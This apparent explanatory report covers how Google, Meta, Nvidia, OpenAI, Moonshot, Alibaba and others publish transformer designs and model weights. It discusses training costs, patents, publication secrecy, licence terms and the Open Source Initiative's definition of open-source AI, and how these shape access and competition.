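# Open release of transformer architectures and language models by large technology companies: effects on access and competition

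## Architectures, weights and the companies that release them

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and companies count and price the use of these models in tokens. Nearly all of today's models build on the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Since then, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Alibaba and others have published many of their designs online for free, and in many cases the finished models too.

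A model's architecture is its design, which specifies the calculations the program performs and their order. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations. Developers set them by training the model, which means running an enormous amount of text through the program and adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. Running the finished model requires both the architecture and the weights, because the program produces gibberish without trained weights.

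A model is open-weight when anyone can download its weights, and closed when people can use it only through its maker's products, a paid interface or a licensed host. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat apps and paid interfaces, to models whose makers publish weights, training data and code without restriction. Most "open" models fall short of the last level because their makers release the weights under a licence but share little of the training data or code.

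### One model from design to sale

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is a useful example because the company published much more than the model's weights. The technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), gives the architecture in a diagram and a table of fifteen numbers. The program turns each token into a list of 8,192 numbers and passes the lists through 108 layers. Some layers use attention, the transformer's characteristic step, in which the program compares each token with the ones before it and mixes in information from the relevant ones. Others use Mamba, a method that needs less computation and carries forward a running summary of fixed size. In a third kind of layer, a small router picks 22 of 512 blocks of weights, called experts, for each token. As a result, the model uses only 55 billion of its 550 billion weights on any one token. The report describes all of this in a few pages, from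 which a competent engineer could rebuild the program.

Training is the main expense. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to the token that came next. Nvidia did this over 20 trillion tokens, choosing the first 15 trillion for variety and the last 5 trillion for quality. Web text, some filtered and some synthetic, made up about 49% of the first batch and 38% of the second.

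By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active weight per token. For Nvidia's model, with 55 billion active weights and 20 trillion training tokens, that is 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion, or about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. In a late stage that extended the model to texts of a million tokens, Nvidia divided the work 32 ways along the text, 8 ways inside each layer and 2 ways by depth, so a single copy of the model required 512 of its GB200 chips. More generally, Bengio and colleagues report that first-stage training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

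Training at this scale can go wrong even when a company has the money for it. At around 8 trillion tokens, the error on Nvidia's run began to rise instead of falling. The engineers traced this to a step where they had started rounding numbers more coarsely to save time, so they went back to an earlier saved copy and undid the change. The error rose again at around 16 trillion tokens, and this time they found no cause. They kept the run stable by shrinking the adjustments to the model's weights earlier than planned, and settled for stopping at 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia published this episode too, so the few rivals that train at the same scale can learn from it.

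Companies can also publish data and recipes, and Nvidia has released a large amount of both, which others have used. Two Nvidia collections alone supply 12.7% of the training mix listed in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). These releases do not give others access to chips.

The first stage yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. To turn it into an assistant, Nvidia's engineers trained it further on worked examples, rewarded it for correct answers to tasks that software can check, and trained more than ten specialist versions, then combined their skills in one model. For many of the worked examples, Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, used other companies' open-weight models. These included DeepSeek-V3.2, from a Chinese start-up, and gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI, an American company that keeps most of its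 models closed. This practice of training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

A released model is a file that people can download and copy. In July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI published one of the largest, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. According to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026), the download is 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per weight. It fits on an ordinary consumer hard drive, and anyone with a fast connection can copy it in an afternoon. Bengio and colleagues stress that no one can recall weights after people have downloaded them, whereas the maker of a closed model can change or withdraw it for all users at once.

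Anyone who has the weights can also alter them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of data, and the published result is called a derivative. People also make derivatives by compressing a model or merging it with another. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a derivative made by fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion weights from the same family as the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra. The training data included Welsh legislation, proceedings of the Welsh parliament and chats in Welsh. These three sets made up about 46 million of the roughly 712 million tokens, and most of the rest were records of work at a computer terminal. Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on 20 trillion tokens, roughly 28,000 times as many as the whole fine-tuning mixture.

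Inference, or running a finished model to get answers, takes about two operations per active weight per token by a similar rule of thumb, which comes to about 110 billion operations per token for Nemotron 3 Ultra. That is trivial next to training, but it recurs with every token of every answer. For small users, memory is usually the harder constraint, since the machine has to hold all 550 billion of Nemotron's weights even though it uses only a tenth of them at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents a model with 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active, that runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Kimi K3 is more than three times that size, and the analyst firm RedMonk considers it impractical to run locally in *How to Think About Open Weight Models*.

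Architecture also affects how many tokens a given chip can produce. Nvidia reports that its model produces 5.9 times as many tokens as GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 1.6 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, at similar accuracy and on the same type of chip. Some of the gap may come from software, because Nvidia ran its own model on its own inference program and the competitors' models on a different one.

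Most customers never handle weights. They pay by the token to use a model that someone else runs, or they subscribe to an app. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. An open release normally covers the model but not the users or the data centres needed to serve millions of them, which stay with the companies that already have them.

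### The layers of the industry

Meta's release of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 involved nearly every part of the industry. Meta, the model maker, trained the model and decided how to release it. It lists versions of the software tuned for AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia chips. The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own data centres and rent out computing, all offered the weights on their platforms. Hugging Face, the main public library of models, also offered them.

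The next layer is the hosts, such as Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten, which run models on their own machines and sell access. A host can charge for a model it did not train, and several hosts can sell access to the same model at once. Downstream developers adapt the model or build products on it, often with free tools. For example, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes software for fine-tuning that model, both on worked examples and by reward. The last layer is the users of those products, many of whom do not know which model they are using.

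Most of the large companies work in more than one layer. Google comes closest to working in all of them. It designs AI chips, rents out computing, trains the closed Gemini models and the open-weight Gemma models, and builds both into its own products. Nvidia sells the chips most of the others depend on and publishes the Nemotron models. Microsoft and Alibaba both run large clouds, but RedMonk judges that Alibaba has pushed much harder on its own models, the Qwen family, while Microsoft has relied on selling other companies' models alongside small ones of its own such as Phi. IBM's open-weight Granite models have 30 billion weights or fewer and are meant for business clients, who may also buy IBM's software and consulting.

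Advertising funds Meta and much of Google. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, that income can pay for developing and running models, which gives the two companies an edge over laboratories that depend on subscriptions and paid access. OpenAI and Anthropic, two such laboratories, have no older business to support them and rent much of their computing from the cloud companies. OpenAI has released a few open-weight models, while Anthropic's models are closed.

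### Releases since 2017

None of these positions has been very stable. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, writes that OpenAI published its first language model with code and weights, released the second in stages because of worries about misuse, and kept the third closed. Some observers noted at the time that OpenAI had become secretive just as its models became commercially valuable. OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025, after six years.

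Meta has switched between restricted and open releases more quickly. It intended the first LLaMA for approved researchers, but the weights leaked within a week. Less than five months later, it offered Llama 2 as a free download. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark as a closed model, with terms that Fortune (2026) described as more restrictive than those of rivals' paid models. Six months after that, it published the weights of a later version. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the more advanced Muse Wonder remains closed.

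| Date | Release | Company | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Transformer | Google | The architecture, in a research paper |
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | Code and weights |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | Code and weights |
| February to November 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | A small version first, the full weights nine months later |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | Paid access only |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | Weights for approved researchers, then a public leak |
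| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | Weights |
| February 2024 | Gemma | Google | Weights of small models |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Weights of a model close to the best closed ones |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI | Weights in two sizes |
| 2026 | Gemma 4 | Google | Weights |
| June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | Weights, datasets and training recipes |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Weights, 2.8 trillion of them |
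| Summer 2026 | Qwen 3.8 | Alibaba | Weights in two sizes, the larger on stricter terms |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Meta | Weights, 816 billion of them |

Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks, 51% are open in some fashion, and several companies have both open and closed models, so it makes more sense to classify individual releases as open or closed than to classify companies. Most of the very best models are closed. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on its Kimi site in July 2026, it ranked the model behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both closed, and ahead of everything else it had tested. Moonshot also promised to release the weights by 27 July, and Chang (2026) confirms in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* that it did so.

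Some language models that were very expensive to train, and are modestly behind the best in the world, are now free to copy. Which researchers, companies and public bodies can now run, study or change a model they could never have trained? And which sellers of chips, computing, models and products have gained or lost market power now that companies give so many models away?

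## What publishing an architecture gives away

Google released the transformer in 2017 as a fifteen-page paper about machine translation, with some code. The release did not include a language model.

### The attention formula

Before the transformer, the best translation programs were recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a list of numbers after each word. The program computes each list from the previous one, so it cannot start on the fiftieth word until it has finished the forty-ninth. This wastes most of the power of graphics chips, which are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once. Reading in order also makes distant words hard to connect. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", where a recurrent network has to work through every word between "bank" and "river" before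 it can determine which kind of bank is meant.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed recurrence altogether. They kept attention, which earlier programs had mostly used as an addition to a recurrent network, and defined it as follows:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

The program starts with a list of 512 numbers for each token. It multiplies that list by each of three tables of learned weights to get three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. *Q*, *K* and *V* are these lists stacked into tables, with one row per token. Loosely, the query represents what sort of word would help to interpret this one, the key represents what sort of word this one is, and the value holds the information to pass on.

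To compute *QK*ᵀ, the program multiplies each query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which gives one score for every pair of tokens. It then divides every score by √*d*ₖ, where *d*ₖ is the length of a query or key. In the paper, *d*ₖ is 64, so the program divides by 8. Without this step, the scores would tend to grow with *d*ₖ, nearly all the weight would fall on a single token, and training would barely adjust the model. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which makes the results positive and makes them add up to one. The program uses these results as weights in an average of the values.

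Suppose "bank" scores 3 with "river", 1 with "arrived" and 0 with "the", ignoring the other words. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the weights are 84%, 11% and 4%. The new list of numbers for "bank" comes mostly from "river".

The model does this eight times in parallel, each time with different learned tables, and passes the result for each token through a small ordinary neural network. Six such layers form the encoder, which processes the source sentence, and six more form the decoder, which produces the translation. An average ignores word order, so the program also adds a pattern of sines and cosines to each token's numbers to mark its position.

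Within a layer, the calculation for one token does not need the result for any other, so a chip can do them all at the same time. During training the correct translation is already available, so the model can predict every word of it at once. It sets the scores for later words to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero, so each prediction uses only the words before it. Only training gets the full benefit, since a finished model still has to write one token at a time.

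The drawback of attention is that it compares every token with every other. For a text of *n* tokens and lists of *d* numbers, it takes on the order of *n*²*d* operations per layer, while a recurrent network takes *nd*². With 50 tokens and lists of 512 numbers, attention needs about a tenth of the arithmetic that a recurrent network does. Beyond 512 tokens it needs more, and at a million tokens the amount of arithmetic is enormous, which helps to explain why Nvidia mixed Mamba layers into Nemotron 3 Ultra.

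The paper reports results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation overlaps with human ones. The larger of its two models scored 28.4 translating English to German, more than two points above the previous best, and 41.8 translating English to French (one passage gives 41.0). It trained for three and a half days on a single machine with eight Nvidia chips. The smaller model trained in twelve hours and beat every earlier system at English to German, with less than a twentieth of the computation used for the previous best.

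### Rebuilding and reusing the transformer

A competent team could repeat all of this. The German training data were a standard public set of 4.5 million sentence pairs. Vaswani and colleagues listed the size of every layer, the settings of the training software and the formula for how fast to adjust the weights. They also reported how design changes affected translation quality. For example, using one attention calculation per layer instead of eight lowered the score by 0.9 BLEU, while learning the position markers instead of using sines and cosines made almost no difference. These results save a rival weeks of failed experiments. Google also published the code, and Uszkoreit told readers that they could train their own transformer with "just a few commands".

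University courses spread the methods further. In early 2019 the University of Toronto assigned students to build attention-based translation models in *CSC421 Winter 2019 Programming Assignment 3* (2019), and Vaswani and Huang (2019) presented the transformer to a Stanford class in *Self-Attention For Generative Models*.

According to *Alternative Architectures*, a survey page on translation research, Chen and colleagues (2018) traced many of the transformer's reported gains in quality to a handful of training tricks. Their best results came from a transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder. The scores therefore depended on the training details in the paper as well as the architecture, and both were worth having. Recurrent networks could not easily match the transformer's training speed, which mattered more as models grew.

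The versions that came to dominate the industry each used half of the original transformer. According to Analytics India Magazine, a later paper from Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, dropped the encoder and kept the decoder. OpenAI used a decoder-only transformer for GPT-1 in June 2018 and trained it in about a month on eight graphics chips. *Encoders, Decoders, and Cross-Attention*, from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, puts the GPT series, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 in the same decoder-only family. Wolfe's *Decoder-Only Transformers* describes the later history as making the model much larger, modifying it slightly and training it more extensively.

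Google's BERT, released in October 2018, uses only the encoder half of the transformer. Google trained it to fill in missing words in about 3.3 billion words of text from books and Wikipedia, which took four days on 64 of the company's own chips for the larger version. BERT was good at sorting texts, finding answers in a passage and judging whether two sentences agreed, but it could not write essays. Google published the weights as well as the code, so others could skip this training and adapt the model to a task in a few hours on one graphics chip. Within weeks, engineers at Hugging Face, then a small start-up, rewrote the code for Facebook's rival programming framework, and their version grew into the most widely used library for running such models.

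For RoBERTa, in 2019, Facebook's researchers kept BERT's architecture almost unchanged but did not start from Google's weights. They trained the model for longer on about ten times as much text, beat Google's scores, and concluded that Google had trained BERT far too little. Publishing the design had let a competitor with enough chips get better results from it than Google had. Google benefited from BERT too, and began using it in its search engine that same year.

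### Ideas, chips and engineers

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it leaves no less for others. The attention formula is non-rival, since OpenAI's use of it didn't limit Google's. A chip is a rival good because it cannot train one company's model while it is training another's. Data are harder to classify. Copying a file costs almost nothing, but its owner can refuse to share it, and collecting and cleaning text takes engineers and chips.

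Engineers are also a rival resource, since one company's employment of them limits their availability to others. Google lost all eight people who wrote "Attention Is All You Need". Neuron Makers' *Part V · The Transformer* lists the companies that seven of them helped found, including the model makers Cohere, Character.AI, Adept, Essential AI and Sakana, the biology company Inceptive, and the blockchain company NEAR. The eighth, Łukasz Kaiser, joined OpenAI.

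Noam Shazeer's career gives a rough idea of what such people are worth. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) says that he left Google in frustration at its slowness to turn an early chatbot into a product, and co-founded Character.AI. In 2024, seven years after publishing the transformer architecture he had helped to design, Google brought him back through a licensing deal for a reported $2.7 billion. That price covered more than one man, since *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026) notes that the deal also brought a team of his researchers. He left again in June 2026 for OpenAI.

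OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and, from 2020, offered the model only as a paid service. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless described its architecture in detail, including its 96 layers, its 175 billion weights and the 12,288 numbers it uses to represent each token. Apart from a variation in how some layers apply attention, GPT-3 was a larger version of GPT-2, which was already public. Competitors therefore did not have to work out the architecture themselves.

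They still had to pay for the training. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, training 175 billion weights on 300 billion tokens takes about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, more than 13,000 times as many as the larger translation model of 2017 took. The eight-chip machine that trained that model in three and a half days would have needed about 130 years. OpenAI also described two collections of books in the training data only by name and size.

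Well-funded companies got past these obstacles fairly quickly. Naver, the South Korean internet company, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, both announced models of similar size within about fifteen months. In May 2022 Meta followed with OPT-175B, trained on 992 Nvidia chips, and reported that hardware failures had forced its engineers to restart training manually at least 35 times in two months. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that had set out to reproduce GPT-3, had the same published design but much less hardware. In February 2022 it released a model with 20 billion weights, about a ninth the size of GPT-3, trained on 96 chips that a cloud company provided.

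Publishing an architecture let several firms build their own large models, but it helped groups without a data centre much less. This gap was smaller in 2018, when OpenAI could train GPT-1 on the same number of chips as Google had used for the transformer. As training runs grew, the published idea became a smaller part of what a newcomer needed, and computing power itself became a source of control.

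### Google's patents

A non-rival idea can still be owned. Google filed its first patent application on the transformer on 23 May 2017, twenty days before the paper appeared, and later obtained patents in several countries that can run until about 2038.

These patents may also cover GPT-style models, which use only a decoder, although developers sometimes assume they cover only the full encoder and decoder. The first claim of a follow-on patent from July 2020, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), describes a decoder with self-attention without mentioning an encoder. Google also holds patents specifically on the decoder-only design. An inventor's page in a patent database (Trea, *Ryan Sepassi*) dates the first to January 2023, and another, *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues,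 2024), followed a year later. No court has decided whether today's models infringe any of these patents.

There is no public record of Google suing anyone over the transformer. Google released its 2017 code under a licence that includes the patent rights needed to use that code, but developers who write their own version cannot rely on that licence. Google has also promised not to sue users, distributors or developers of open-source software unless they attack first. The promise covers only "specified patents", according to Google's *Reforming the patent system to support American innovation*.

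Google has not given up its patent rights. DeLaine Prado, Google's general counsel, writes in *How the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office can help America* (2025) that the company leads in patented generative AI and holds some of the field's "seminal inventions". DeLaine Prado also asks the patent office to make it easier to cancel bad patents, which a company would want if it expected both to sue and to be sued. OpenAI promised in 2024 to use its patents only defensively, and some lawyers read the pledge as preparation for lawsuits, according to Haynes Boone's *Blikshteyn in Bloomberg Law* (2024).

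Lawsuits over AI patents may become more common. Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started—But It’s Coming Fast* (2026) counts more than 32,000 American patents granted in 2025 in the class that covers neural networks, and only 53 district court lawsuits that year over patents in that class. Its author, a patent lawyer, expects a wave of cases like the one that followed smartphones. A Texas company has already sued Anthropic over a set of patents on attention, according to Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*. Google could use its transformer patents in a dispute, but so far they have not visibly slowed anyone down.

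### Why companies published, and why some stopped

Google's decision was ordinary at the time. *Meet the $4 Billion AI Superstars That Google Lost* (2023) describes sharing new techniques as common practice among technology companies. They did so in large part to recruit researchers. Many of the best came from universities, where careers depend on publications, and were reluctant to join a company that would keep their work secret. ProMarket recounts that Google spent tens of millions of dollars hiring leading researchers and bought the London laboratory DeepMind for $650 million in 2014. Björkegren recalls that OpenAI, founded in 2015 with far less money than Google, said it would encourage its staff to publish and would share any patents with the world.

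Publishing also built a company's reputation and let outsiders improve on its work. For example, the Mamba method in Nvidia's Nemotron models came from two university researchers who were trying to fix the transformer's trouble with long texts. In 2017, publishing also seemed to give away little, because the transformer paper was about translation and no one was selling a chatbot that competitors would want to copy.

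By 2023 OpenAI was selling a language model. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published that March, describes a transformer trained to predict the next token and gives many pages of test scores. It omits the model's size, architectural details, hardware, amount of computation, training data and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. Björkegren quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, predicting that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI is unwise. The safety argument does not depend on commercial motives, but both reasons led to the same omissions, and outsiders cannot tell how much each one counted. Rivals had lacked the means to build GPT-3 even though they knew its design, and for GPT-4 they also had to guess at the design.

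Google also made publication harder after it merged Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind in 2023, the Financial Times reported in April 2025. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report's description of a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a review in which researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, the laboratory also held back work that made Google's models look weak or exposed flaws in OpenAI's.

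The account of DeepMind's six-month publication embargo comes from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The embargo only delays publication, but a rival that learns of a method six months late may already have trained its next model without it.

Secrecy makes it harder to recruit staff, though the effect is hard to measure. Of the people who left Google DeepMind over twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks AI talent, cited in Fortune (2026). Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. The timing is consistent with this, but there are other explanations. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the designs of their best models either,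 and Kahn points to Google's bureaucracy and to the fortunes that staff could make when those two companies go public.

These moves also limit what secrecy can achieve. An engineer who changes employers may not take documents along, but she still knows which experiments failed. Patents would protect a method even after such a move, but they require a public description of it, and several laboratories seem to prefer secrecy. PatentVest, which sells patent research, finds that OpenAI leaves much of its science unpatented, partly because it keeps some as trade secrets and partly because it published the rest years ago. Anthropic owns about seventeen groups of related patents but originally filed only about one of them itself.

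### Designs published since 2025

Chinese companies, by contrast, publish their architectures. DeepSeek's papers describe its models in enough detail that competitors have rebuilt them. One of its methods, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory needed for inference. A model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which can fill a chip's memory when the text is long. DeepSeek's method stores a much shorter compressed vector for each token and recovers the keys and values from it. In a 2024 model, this cut the stored data by 93% compared with DeepSeek's previous model.

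In July 2025 Moonshot used the method in Kimi K2, a direct competitor to DeepSeek's own models. The K2 technical report describes the architecture as similar to that of DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot raised the number of experts in each layer from 256 to 384 and cut the number of parallel attention calculations from 128 to 64. Its engineers could focus on such adjustments because DeepSeek had already tested the rest at great expense.

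DeepSeek then tried to reduce the *n*² computation in attention itself. In September 2025 it published a design in which a lightweight component first scores all the earlier tokens, and the full attention calculation uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. Z.ai adopted the design in GLM-5 in early 2026.

Training methods have spread in the same way. Muon, a procedure for adjusting weights, began as the work of an independent American researcher and a few collaborators. In February 2025 Moonshot showed how to use it on large models and reported that it needed about half the usual computation to reach the same quality. Z.ai used it a few months later for GLM-4.5. Chinese companies have also built on American architecture research. In late 2024 researchers at MIT and Nvidia published Gated DeltaNet, a relative of attention that needs less computation. Within a year Alibaba had built it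 into a Qwen model and Moonshot had published an extension.

Halving the computation is very valuable to a company that is short of chips, so published methods can partly make up for a lack of rival inputs. But they also help OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which can read the same papers and apply the results on far more hardware. These companies disclose so little about how their best models work that outsiders can't tell how much they have borrowed.

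## What downloadable weights permit and what licences withhold

Publishing an architecture saves other companies the design work, and publishing weights saves them the training as well. The licence determines what people may do with downloaded weights, and its terms vary from company to company and sometimes between two sizes of the same model.

### Five degrees of openness

The most restricted form of public access is a paid interface. The customer's software sends text to the maker's servers and gets text back. Customers never hold the weights, so they cannot inspect them, and they can fine-tune the model only if the maker sells that as a service. They can usually build the answers into their own products, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid using those answers to develop competing models. Customers also lose the model when its maker retires it. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI”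 Means* cites two Claude models that Anthropic removed from its paid interface in 2026. Developers who had built on them had to switch models to keep their applications working.

With a gated download, the maker decides who gets the model file. For the first LLaMA, Meta reviewed researchers' applications one by one and allowed only non-commercial work. For Llama 2, it made access easier, asking people to give their details on a web form and accept the licence. Gating gives the maker a list of users and evidence that each agreed to the terms. Once users have the file, they can run and alter the model on their own machines, and the maker can't switch it off.

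Many companies let anyone download the weights but attach their own licence, which may limit who can sell the model or what people can use it for. Others use a standard permissive licence, usually MIT or Apache 2.0, both of which programmers have used for decades. These allow anyone to run, change and sell the model for any purpose, provided they pass on the licence and copyright notices. Apache 2.0 is explicitly perpetual and irrevocable. It also grants the patent rights needed to use the licensed work, so people who use a Google model under this licence face much less risk from Google's transformer patents.

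The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI also requires developers to release the training code and a detailed description of the data. AI Central gives the example of OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, which publishes the training data themselves.

| Degree | Run on own machines | Inspect | Modify | Resell | Train other models on its outputs | Keep using after withdrawal |
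|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid interface | No | No | Only through the maker's service | Inside a product | Not competing models | No |
| Gated download | After approval | Weights | Yes | Depends on the licence | Depends on the licence | Yes |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | Yes | Weights | Yes | Often only below a size limit | Varies | Yes, unless in breach |
| Open weights, permissive licence | Yes | Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
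| Open-source AI | Yes | Weights, training code and data description | Yes, including the training process | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The biggest practical change is from a paid interface to a downloadable model, whatever the licence. Restrictive licences still leave the maker some legal power over downloaded copies. Under the Llama licences, for example, Meta can terminate the rights of a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the model.

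### What the licences require

| Model | Licence | Main commercial limit | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to Llama 4 | Meta's own | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release need Meta's permission | Acceptable-use policy; limits on training other models, which Meta later relaxed |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta's own | Companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue need a separate licence to use it in products | "Built with Muse" label; acceptable-use policy; terms extend to outputs |
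| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | None | "Kimi K2" label above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Large businesses that sell access to models need a separate agreement | – |
| Qwen 3.8, 2.4 trillion weights | Restrictive | Restricted commercial use | – |
| Qwen 3.8, 27 billion weights; Gemma 4; gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | None | Keep notices and mark changed files; patent rights end for anyone who sues over patents in the model |

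Meta aimed the user limit in its Llama licences at its largest rivals. Fortune (2023) reported that under the Llama 2 licence, any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission. Under Meta's Llama 3.2 licence, the count covers only the calendar month before that version's release, so a start-up that passed 700 million users years later would not need permission. The clause therefore affected almost no one beyond a handful of companies that were already very large, such as Google and Apple.

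The limit for Muse Spark Open affects many more companies. It applies to any company with total revenue above $20 million a month, however little of that comes from AI (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). A regional supermarket chain with sales of $25 million a month would need an agreement with Meta before it put a Muse chatbot on its website. It could still use the model for internal research and applications. Meta describes the licence's conditions as "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

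Meta has also restricted where people can use its models. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of licence texts, reproduces the acceptable-use policy for Llama 4. The policy gives people living in the European Union and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released were multimodal, so a German company could not legally build on either. It could still buy a finished product containing one, since the policy exempts end users.

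Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and K3. K2 was released under the MIT licence with one added paragraph, which required large commercial users to display the model's name. Willison (2026) notes that the K3 licence is no longer labelled a modified MIT licence and requires large companies that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Lambert connects clauses like this with plans to share revenue with hosts.

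AI Central, writing in mid-2026, described permissive licences as the default among major model makers, with Llama as the only exception. By October, Kimi K3, the large Qwen 3.8 and Muse Spark Open had all come out with commercial restrictions. Smaller models have mostly stayed permissive. Alibaba released the 27-billion-weight Qwen 3.8 under Apache 2.0, and Meta did the same with the 30-billion-weight Muse Glimmer. This is probably because many businesses can run these models themselves, so a maker gives up little hosting income by releasing them freely. A model with trillions of weights needs a data centre, and whoever runs it can charge for it. Size isn't the only factor, though, since Z.ai released the 744-billion-weight GLM-5 under the MIT licence.

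The terms on outputs matter to anyone who wants to use one model to train another. Llama 2's licence banned using the model to improve any other large language model. From Llama 3.1, Meta allowed this if developers began the name of any resulting model they distributed with "Llama". Lambert writes that the Muse licence also applies all its restrictions to outputs and derivatives, which makes it unclear whether developers can safely use the model to produce training data. Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, raised a similar problem with Kimi K2's short clause, asking whether it would cover someone who only used Kimi to clean a dataset and then trained a separate model on it. Apache 2.0 and MIT impose no conditions on outputs.

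Many users ignore these terms. Lambert says that almost nobody complies with the labelling rules, and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations of the licence, which no court has tested. That is somewhat reassuring for hobbyists, but a company that expects to be bought or listed on a stock exchange has more reason to worry. Lawyers will check its licences, and an ambiguous clause may lead the company to choose another model.

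### What counts as open source

The Open Source Initiative is a non-profit that has approved software licences since 1998. Its older definition applies to software and has ten points. One is that a licence may not discriminate against any group of people or field of work, so a licence with an acceptable-use policy does not qualify, even if the policy bans only things that most people would want banned.

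In October 2024 the OSI published a separate definition for AI systems. Under this definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. To make this possible, the maker must provide the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The maker does not have to publish the data, but must disclose where they came from, how it selected and filtered them, and where others can get any that are publicly available or for sale.

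That last concession caused most of the dispute. Its supporters point out that a hospital may be allowed to train a model on patient records but not to publish them, and that copyright law in some countries treats training on a book differently from redistributing it. If the definition required all the data, it would exclude such models however much else their makers disclosed. Critics reply that nobody can fully study or rebuild a model without its data, and that the concession lets companies call a system open source while hiding the part they would least like others to examine. A description of the data is a poor way to find out whether a particular book or medical record was in the training set. Meta objected for a different reason, saying there was no single definition of open-source AI. It had been calling its Llama models open source, although they failed even the older definition.

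The large companies have not met even the compromise. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the OSI asks for. Open-source AI is still possible outside this sample of well-known models. The same report describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

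The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's study have a licence the Initiative has approved, but that this does not mean they meet its definition of open-source AI. It argues that without access to the data and code, everyone who builds on a model inherits the original developer's choices as defaults. Models with disclosed training data account for a falling share of downloads.

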